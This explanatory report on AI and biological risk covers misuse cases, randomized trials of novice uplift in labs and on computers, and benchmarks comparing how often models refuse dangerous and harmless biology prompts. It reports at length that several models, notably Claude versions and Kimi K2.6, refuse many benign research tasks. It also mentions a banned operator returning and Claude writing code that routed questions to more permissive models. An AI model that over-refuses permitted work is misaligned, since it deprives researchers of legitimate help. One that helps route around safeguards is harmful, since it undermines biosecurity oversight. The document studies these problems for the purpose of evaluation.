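Anthropic also has an interest in how it presents these events. In its report, it argues for vetting users and keeping records of their conversations, and it published the report nine days after announcing its own vetting program for life scientists. But it also admits that its filter allowed most of the toxin work, that a banned operator soon returned, and that Claude wrote much of the code that steered biology questions to more permissive models. A purely promotional account would probably have left out these awkward details.

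### Arrests, but no known attack

As of early December 2026, no one is publicly known to have completed a biological attack with a chatbot's help, but there have been arrests. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat accused a physician of trying to extract ricin, a poison found in castor beans, for an Islamic State plot. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online.

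In August 2026, an alert from ChatGPT's safety system led to the arrest of a farmer in Brazil who was planning to kill his eight-year-old son (Barić, 2026, *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik*). The case appears to have involved ricin. The man had described his plans to ChatGPT for two months before OpenAI warned the FBI (Uçar, 2026, *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!*). Monitoring may have saved the boy's life. Having an identifiable victim probably made it easier to decide to call the authorities than it was with the hundreds of suspended accounts.

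Biological attacks were already rare before chatbots, so the absence of a completed attack offers only limited reassurance. The New York Times counts a few dozen worldwide since 1970, most of them fairly small. If the total is about 40, there have been roughly three every four years, and ChatGPT has been public for about four years. If chatbots had raised the rate by half, the expected number over that period would have risen from about three to about four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

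Estimates of the present danger therefore depend heavily on expert judgment. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The figure covers both the present and the near future, so it does not show how many thought AI had already increased the risk.

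## Two experiments on whether chatbots help novices do biology

Experiments can include a comparison group, which records of real conversations lack. In February 2026, two research teams published experiments on novices, and their results seem to conflict. One team gave people AI models in a real laboratory and found no clear uplift. The other had people solve biology problems on a computer and found a lot of uplift.

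### The virology test that raised the alarm

Concern about novices had grown because models were scoring well on written biology tests. The most influential of these tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Many of its questions include images. SecureBio wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet and that drew on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of laboratory work.

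Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. According to Zhang and colleagues, a correct answer required picking out every true statement from a list of four to ten, so the score does not mean that the virologists misjudge four out of five problems at work. Random guessing would get a question right about one time in 16 at best.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year. These scores were alarming because a novice would normally need an experienced colleague for this kind of help.

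Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, questioned how much such scores show. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. They argued that a model that fails a biology test probably can't help much with a weapon, but one that passes might still be of little use in a laboratory, where the work is messier than test questions.

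Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than the other common tests. One of the others often resembled a science quiz. In another, models had to find errors that the designers had inserted into published protocols, although an attacker could simply read the correct version. None of the tests measured how hard it is to get a laboratory and equipment without attracting attention, or *somatic* tacit knowledge, the physical skill people learn by doing.

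They also found the companies' own trials hard to interpret. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. That put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%.

Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger. They concluded that settling the skeptics' objections would probably require trials in a physical laboratory.

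### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial in the summer of 2025, through a nonprofit now called Active Site. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half were studying or had studied biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

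The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring liquids and a final exercise in measuring RNA.

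The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could not ask anyone for help, because the researchers blocked email and messaging apps. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The success rates were therefore 5.2% and 6.6%, and dividing one by the other gives the risk ratio:

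(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79.

This ratio is very unstable because so few people succeeded. One more success in the group with models would have raised it to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. If the true success rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, the rate with models could have been as low as 1.6% or as high as 17%. Models might have seriously hindered novices or more than doubled their chances of success, but the trial makes a fivefold improvement unlikely.

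The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. The median predictions were that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

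The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how much models would help. Their predicted rise from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The trial is therefore better evidence that the work is hard than that models make no difference to it.

### Where the models seemed to help

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

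| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The largest difference was in cell culture (growing cells). It narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. But that comparison leaves out everyone who quit, and the models may have affected who did. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

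Hong and colleagues then divided the four main tasks into smaller steps. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of DNA assembly. The steps within a task are not independent, since a person who starts well tends to be counted in several later steps too, so the result is weaker evidence than the count implies. Still, it suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even if few of them finished.

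To get more from the sparse data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any improvement is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The 1.42 figure is still probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit.

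Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models rated it above any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle a dish without contaminating it, which is hard to convey in text.

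### The computer-based study

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. None of the work involved a laboratory. People with access to models answered over 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for people using only the internet.

Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. The interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

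The largest gain was in a programming task about DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 17% to 78%. The exception was Long-Form Virology, a design problem on which people scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that contained the key method, so participants had to understand the paper but not find it. The models did not get the paper. Some models also refused to help, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The lack of a gain may therefore be due more to the task than to the models. It also shows that a chatbot's advantage can disappear when a person already has the right document.

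The study's design was weaker than the laboratory trial's in one respect. The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 people who did programming and long-form problems. Ten others, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Comparing each person's results with and without models controls for differences in ability between people, but six of the eight sets of problems depended on the same ten people.

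The models often did better alone than with a person. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, experts scored 33%, and novices using models scored 25%. People who relied more on the models' suggestions tended to do better. A trial of chatbot health advice found a similar gap between how well models did alone and how well people did with their help. In biology, this gap currently offers some protection, but it could shrink as people get used to working with models.

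The models' safeguards were on in this study, and almost 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. These dated from mid-2025, before Anthropic's broad filter on Fable 5 and OpenAI's two-stage monitoring of GPT-6 Astra.

The two studies measured different things, so the large gain on the computer and the small, uncertain gain in the laboratory are compatible. In Zhang's study, a model could supply the whole answer, and the novice only had to recognize it and pass it on. In the laboratory, the novice also had to carry out the advice, often over several days, and an early mistake could ruin everything that followed. The review likewise suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

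### Trials by companies and governments

AI companies have mostly tested people on written plans. In Anthropic's bioweapon planning trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan, which biodefense experts graded. People using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, so the improvement in models probably mattered. But the trials didn't test whether participants could carry out their plans, and Anthropic calls the trials imperfect proxies for real attempts.

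Companies have also tested people with more training. In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to biology experts and students and found small gains for both, neither statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored nearly twice as high on a written virus reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. People with some training can ask better questions and notice bad answers, so a trial of novices may miss the users who benefit most.

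Before Hong's trial, the laboratory evidence from companies and public research bodies was limited. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, including the people without Claude, which Anthropic took as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many believed. It then helped pay for Hong's trial through the Frontier Model Forum. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot. Employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried a simple exercise with harmless bacteria, some with an OpenAI model and some with only the internet, but there were too few participants for a significant result.

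The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), contains more worrying findings. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they had AI models as when they had only the internet. AISI tested the protocols' feasibility in a laboratory, which makes this stronger evidence than a written test, but writing a workable protocol is still easier than carrying one out.

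AISI also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. This alone does not establish uplift, because some of Hong's participants succeeded at hard tasks with only the internet. The size of the benefit depends on how many novices would have succeeded without the model.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

One interpretation of Hong's trial is that laboratory work depends on skills that a chatbot can't teach. Only four of 77 novices completed three tasks using models that outperformed nearly all virologists on a written test, even with eight weeks, a free laboratory and no safety classifiers. Novices who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. If physical skill is the main obstacle, better answers from chatbots will help novices only slowly, and high scores on written tests exaggerate the danger.

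SecureBio disputes this. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and learn to run a protocol reliably in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, which thousands of high school students learn for an annual biology competition.

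Hong's results support part of this argument. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. Yet more than half of the people without models managed it, and it was the core task at which models seemed to help most. Assembling DNA was much harder, although much of that task is analyzing sequences on a computer. A lack of manual skill does not explain this pattern well.

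Bad advice may explain some of it. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published an analysis of the trial's transcripts and notebooks by SecureBio and the research organization RAND. They followed the 77 people with models through the DNA task:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Started with access to models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
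| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis credited 56 people with requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 who used the right DNA. Dividing by 56 instead gives 21%, which makes the physical work look like the main obstacle. About half of the 56 failed because of a wrong choice that a better model could have corrected.

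This weakens the argument from tacit skill but doesn't refute it. Most of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed in the lab. They may also have been more careful or better prepared than the others, in which case fewer than 41% of the rest would have succeeded with the right advice. The people without models faced the same choices and did about as well at the task overall, so bad advice is a better explanation for why models didn't help than for why novices failed.

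### Low power and old models

The other main interpretation is that the trial was too small, and its models too weak, to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had low *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers calculated afterward that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

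The models are also well out of date. Participants mainly used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and that the older models were much worse at handling poorly written questions. Novices write many such questions, so a trial with current models could plausibly find more uplift.

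Current models still struggle with some of the judgment that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 sets of real laboratory records, asking them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. The startup behind the test graded answers against what the laboratory had decided, so a different but sensible choice could lose points. The test also covered research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, which are more open-ended than following an established method. The result fits SecureBio's view that expert judgment is the hardest skill to acquire, but it is weak evidence on whether models can guide a novice through routine work.

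On balance, the trial is good evidence that models in mid-2025 did not enable many ordinary students to do this work in eight weeks, but poor evidence about models at the end of 2026. The later analysis makes it more likely that the benefit has grown, although a model giving more accurate answers in an old transcript does not show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by early December.

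### What a decisive trial would need

A new trial would need to use current models and finish before they were out of date. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead Hong's trial, counts four major model releases during that trial. METR suggests running such trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies use for each release. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading written test, and occupied four people for more than a year. METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

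The number of participants needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If *p* is the success rate without models and *q* the rate with them, each group needs roughly

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

people. The 7.85 reflects two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Success without models | Success with models | People needed in each group |
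|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.4% (1.42 times) | About 1,500 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (double) | About 320 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% (15 points higher) | About 80 |
| 40% | 56.8% (1.42 times) | About 135 |

A trial the same size as Hong's could therefore detect a gain of 15 percentage points, but confirming the modest 1.42-fold benefit would take about 3,000 people. If participants had enough time that 40% of them succeeded without a model, fewer than 300 people would be enough to detect the same ratio, as the last row of the table shows. More time would also be more realistic, since someone determined to make a weapon would not stop after eight weeks.

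Participants would need more practice with the models too. Hong's participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have been the most useful thing to upload. A trial could add a group with extensive training, to distinguish the help the models can provide from the help beginners get. Another group could use the models with their public safeguards on, to measure how much of the uplift the safeguards remove.

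In a real attempt, the tasks would also have to form one continuous project. Hong's participants could practice the steps separately, with some materials supplied ready-made, and did not have to find a laboratory or buy equipment, which made their work easier. Other features of the study made it harder, including bans on outside help and studying at home.

Novices are only one of the groups that matter. METR wants researchers to start designing trials for experts, though it expects these to be much harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Even a very good trial would have to use harmless stand-ins, so some doubt would remain about how well the results apply to dangerous agents.

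Newer tests without human participants address some of the same questions more cheaply. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of real results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a simulation of how much laboratory work the model can do on its own. Such tests do not measure what a person can do with a model's help, but they will matter more if automated equipment takes over manual work, since a novice's clumsiness would then be less of an obstacle.

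Researchers should also agree in advance on what a result would mean. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results of Hong's trial. They would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, but their median forecast was that only 7% of the group with models would succeed.

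Even the higher figure is below 1%, but the outbreak would be catastrophic, and developers would need time to build new safeguards. METR therefore advises companies to develop and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary. It also warns that waiting for the next trial makes sense only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release.

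## Tests of whether models refuse the right biology questions

Building safeguards before a trial has shown they are needed makes sense only if they stop dangerous requests and little else. In 2026 several groups published benchmarks, or standard sets of test prompts, that test this by putting dangerous and harmless biology questions to the same models and counting the refusals, including those by safety classifiers. The results all show enormous differences between models, but they seem to conflict on whether models refuse too much ordinary science.

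### BioTIER and its three tiers

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's benchmark of 542 prompts. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer | What it covers, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted safety testers | Getting hold of dangerous pathogens |
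| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Vetted scientists | General methods for engineering viruses |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone | Immunology, epidemiology, the history of weapons treaties |

The tier for vetted scientists resembles the trusted access that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. But the benchmark tests the responses the general public gets, so it counts a refusal as correct for all 398 prompts in the two restricted tiers.

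The researchers gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The models that refused least were mostly older, smaller or open-weight. Only ten of the 398 restricted prompts were refused by every model at least seven times out of ten.

A model with a high average refusal rate can still answer most prompts on a particular restricted theme. The four strictest models, all versions of Claude, answered up to 83% of the prompts on one such theme, which the researchers leave unnamed for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it.

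Most models also answered more than 98% of the open tier. The main exceptions were again Claude models, with Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answering 78.7%. The harmless questions they refused were mostly close to the boundary, on topics like virology or biosafety rules. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore calls over-refusal a "minority failure mode". Claude models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, which fits Anthropic's practice of restricting whole subjects.

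Models sometimes refused dangerous requests more often without refusing harmless ones more often. In July 2026 the researchers retested four models, weeks after first testing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate on the open tier had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had apparently put a filter in front of the model, since almost all the refusals now came from the company's interface and none had before.

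This is good evidence that a filter can catch more restricted prompts without blocking more harmless ones, if "harmless" means prompts in the open tier. The rise equals about 111 of the 398 restricted prompts, and some of those were probably questions that a vetted scientist should be able to ask. A virologist without vetted access may have lost useful answers between May and July, and that loss would count as an improvement on BioTIER.

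Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on restricted prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. Companies can change a safeguard without renaming the model, so a score may be out of date within weeks.

A single score also doesn't show which tier the refusals come from. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model ranked second among 13 models by refusing 64.6% of the restricted prompts. But it refused 67.3% of the dual-use research prompts and 62.9% of the catastrophic ones, so it refused the less dangerous material slightly more often.

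### Why the strictest model may not discriminate best

A model that refused everything would get full marks on BioTIER's restricted prompts. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, allows for this. If *s* is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

J = *s* − *f*.

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless ones. It is 0 for a model whose refusals don't depend on content, because a model that refused 60% of requests at random would refuse about 60% of each kind. A negative J means the model refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones. The table gives J for two invented models, each of which receives 100 dangerous and 100 harmless requests.

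| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 92.5% | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| B | 70 | 5 | 37.5% | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 |

Model A refuses far more requests than Model B, but it barely distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones. Model B distinguishes between them much better, but it answers six times as many dangerous requests as Model A.

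J measures how well a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones. It gives equal weight to a percentage point of *s* and a percentage point of *f*, but a developer may not, and still has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose that 20 of a million requests are dangerous, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's filter. Model A would miss one of them and refuse about 900,000 harmless requests. Model B would miss six and refuse about 50,000. Choosing A would therefore stop five more dangerous requests but refuse 850,000 more harmless ones, or 170,000 for each dangerous request stopped. That would be far too many for most kinds of harm, but perhaps not for a pandemic.

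*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) calculated J for 19 models using 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 groups of three. Each group sets essentially the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target differs between prompts. The benign prompt uses a human protein. The borderline prompt uses a target from a serious pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use prompt uses a toxin or a target from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. Differences in refusals within a group should therefore reflect the target, not the task.

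The models' strict refusal rates across all the prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Strict refusal doesn't include answers that help only in part. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 74.6% | 0.677 |
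| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused most often but barely distinguished between questions it should refuse and questions it should answer. Grok 4.20 had the highest J but ranked seventh for overall refusals. It failed to refuse nearly a fifth of the dual-use prompts, while all four Claude models refused all of them.

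A stricter model can also refuse more benign research without refusing any more dual-use requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the benign prompts and all of the dual-use ones. Opus 4.7 also refused all of the dual-use prompts, but it refused more than three quarters of the benign ones, so J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Opus 4.7 might still be harder to jailbreak, which RefusalBench does not test.

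The prompts within each group match well but not perfectly. In a published example, the wording varies a little between versions, and the dual-use prompt describes its target as a "select agent", the US government's term for a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. A model could do well on such a prompt by reacting to the label, without using any information about the protein.

J also depends on which requests count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 extra prompts that openly seek harm and have no research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use prompts. Its J therefore rises from 0.132, which suggests a careless model, to 0.922, which suggests an excellent one, when the openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use prompts as the dangerous set.

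Part of the gap comes from answers that are neither full help nor refusal. Gemini gave partial help on 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and nine of the 18 leading models in the study often hedged but still helped. OpenAI deliberately produces such answers through its limit on detail. Their safety depends on their content, which RefusalBench does not grade.

### Hazards that the wording does not reveal

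The prompts in BioTIER and RefusalBench mostly state what the user wants. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether AI agents notice hazards that a request's wording conceals. Of its 107 tasks, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are fictional requests that look like ordinary research but contain a hazard, which the agent can usually detect only by analyzing an attached file.

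The researchers tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and agent software. These combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Even the combination that refused the most hazards missed more than a third of them. Nearly all the combinations refused a larger share of routine tasks than of hazards, which would give them a negative J.

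Combinations that refused more routine work also tended to refuse more hazards. The correlation between the two rates was 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that both kinds of refusal were mainly reactions to surface wording. Ordinary papers on infectious disease contain many words such as "pathogen", which can set off a filter that doesn't examine the attached data.

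The test's design explains part of this result. Its writers kept obvious warning words out of the concealed hazards, while the routine tasks often contained them, so a filter that relies mainly on such words was bound to do badly. This wording is fair, since a sophisticated attacker would choose words with the same care, but it means that the refusal rates cannot be generalized to all biology requests.

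A model that examines the data might reject more hazards. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% when they were given the task itself. The improvement is small, and the researchers call it preliminary because company filters blocked so many tasks before the models could process them.

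### Which part of the system refuses

In most combinations that Wintermute and colleagues tested, the company's filter refused more often than the model did. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined 4%. The same is true outside biology. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's classifier blocked 17.4% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look alarming, and the model declined another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model would not have removed that share.

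The distinction matters to a business that builds a biology assistant on someone else's model, because it can add a filter of its own but cannot switch off the provider's. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, works out the consequence. If the provider refuses a share *P* of legitimate requests, and the added filter interferes with a share *D* of the rest, the total share affected is

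*P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*.

For instance, if *P* is 30% and *D* is 10%, the total is 37%. The total can never be less than *P*, however good the added filter is. Mahato set a limit of 20% on interference with legitimate questions. On a set of legitimate biology questions, Anthropic's own refusals were 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Sonnet 4.6, so no added filter could have met the limit with either model. Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none of these questions.

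Mahato keeps four results separate instead of combining them into one score:

- how many ordinary biology questions the system answers correctly
- how often it interferes with legitimate requests
- how much more often it interferes with dual-use requests than with matched benign ones, which is J under another name
- how many correct answers it gives on a test of hazardous knowledge.

One system is better than another only if it does at least as well on all four and better on at least one. Mahato calls the set of systems that no other beats in this sense the utility-risk frontier. A developer can choose among them according to how much usefulness it is willing to lose. "Uplift" in the paper's title means a change in these benchmark results, not in what a person can do.

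Counting the provider's refusals separately from those of an added filter can change which one gets credit for stopping requests. One system combined Claude Opus 4.5 with a filter based on features of the text. On the RefusalBench prompts, the system stopped all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 benign ones, for a J of 0.553. The filter added nothing, because Anthropic had already refused all the dual-use prompts before they reached it.

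Mahato also tried to use AI models as graders to measure what information remained in an answer after editing. None of the graders met the accuracy standards he had set in advance. The study therefore shows how often a system intervened, but not whether a softened answer was safer.

### Is over-refusal rare or common?

BioTIER suggests that over-refusal is uncommon outside the Claude models, while RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal suggest that it greatly hinders researchers. The same model can get very different results on two benchmarks, so the conflict does not arise because one side tested weaker models.

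| Model | Refused in BioTIER's open tier | Refused among RefusalBench's benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 91.5% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. BioTIER's open tier has 144 prompts spread evenly over 24 themes, including biochemistry, genetics and parasitology. These prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, and a student or teacher might ask many of them. The benign prompts in RefusalBench ask for multi-step design work on human proteins, of the kind a drug company might do. The Claude models refused about 10% of the benign prompts on predicting a protein's structure, but 84% of those on designing an enzyme.

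Mahato's results show the same effect within a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 refused none of a sample of ordinary laboratory research questions, such as interpreting a figure, but it refused 45% of RefusalBench's benign prompts. It also refused 30% of the harmless questions that Mahato took from *BioCalibrate*, a benchmark in which Rahul Kumar, an independent researcher, paired each harmless question with a dangerous one.

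The benchmarks also define "benign" differently. Under BioTIER, models should help only vetted scientists, not the public, with several standard virology methods, such as measuring how much virus a sample contains. The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal come from published papers, some of them in virology. Refusing to help an unvetted virologist may therefore be scored as correct in BioTIER but as a refusal of legitimate work in BioSecBench-Refusal.

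A refusal rate that hardly bothers a student using a chat could make an automated laboratory tool unreliable. The student can rephrase a refused question, but an agent working through a long analysis may have to stop. If any refusal ended the task and each step had an independent 5% chance of refusal, an agent would finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain, because it refused nearly all of RefusalBench's benign prompts but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's restricted ones, which should have been much more alarming. The two teams may have used different hosts or settings. Weidener and colleagues told every model that it was a computational biology research assistant. When they tried other opening instructions on five models, refusal rates for the non-Anthropic models varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, mostly because one version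 told the models to refuse when in doubt. Neither Kimi result is strong evidence until someone has reconciled the two.

For most models, though, both findings can be true. If a model refuses 1% of harmless ordinary biology questions and 50% of harmless professional ones, and professional questions make up 2% of the total, it refuses only about 2% overall (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%). These numbers are invented, since none of the benchmarks samples real traffic, but they show that a model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse many of the questions researchers ask.

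On this evidence, most models rarely over-refuse general questions, but over-refusal is severe for some leading models in some kinds of professional work. None of the studies measures how much time researchers lose or how many projects they abandon because of it. The finding that over-refusal is "costly" is therefore based on refusal rates and researchers' accounts of their own work.

### Who decides what a model should refuse

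The benchmarks disagree even about similar requests. One of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and refusing it raises the model's J. BioSecBench-Refusal classes a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin as routine, because scientists do such work to develop antivenoms, and it counts a refusal against the model as lost research. Something that binds to a toxin is often a possible antidote, so the RefusalBench label looks doubtful here, although the bacterial toxin is much more tightly regulated.

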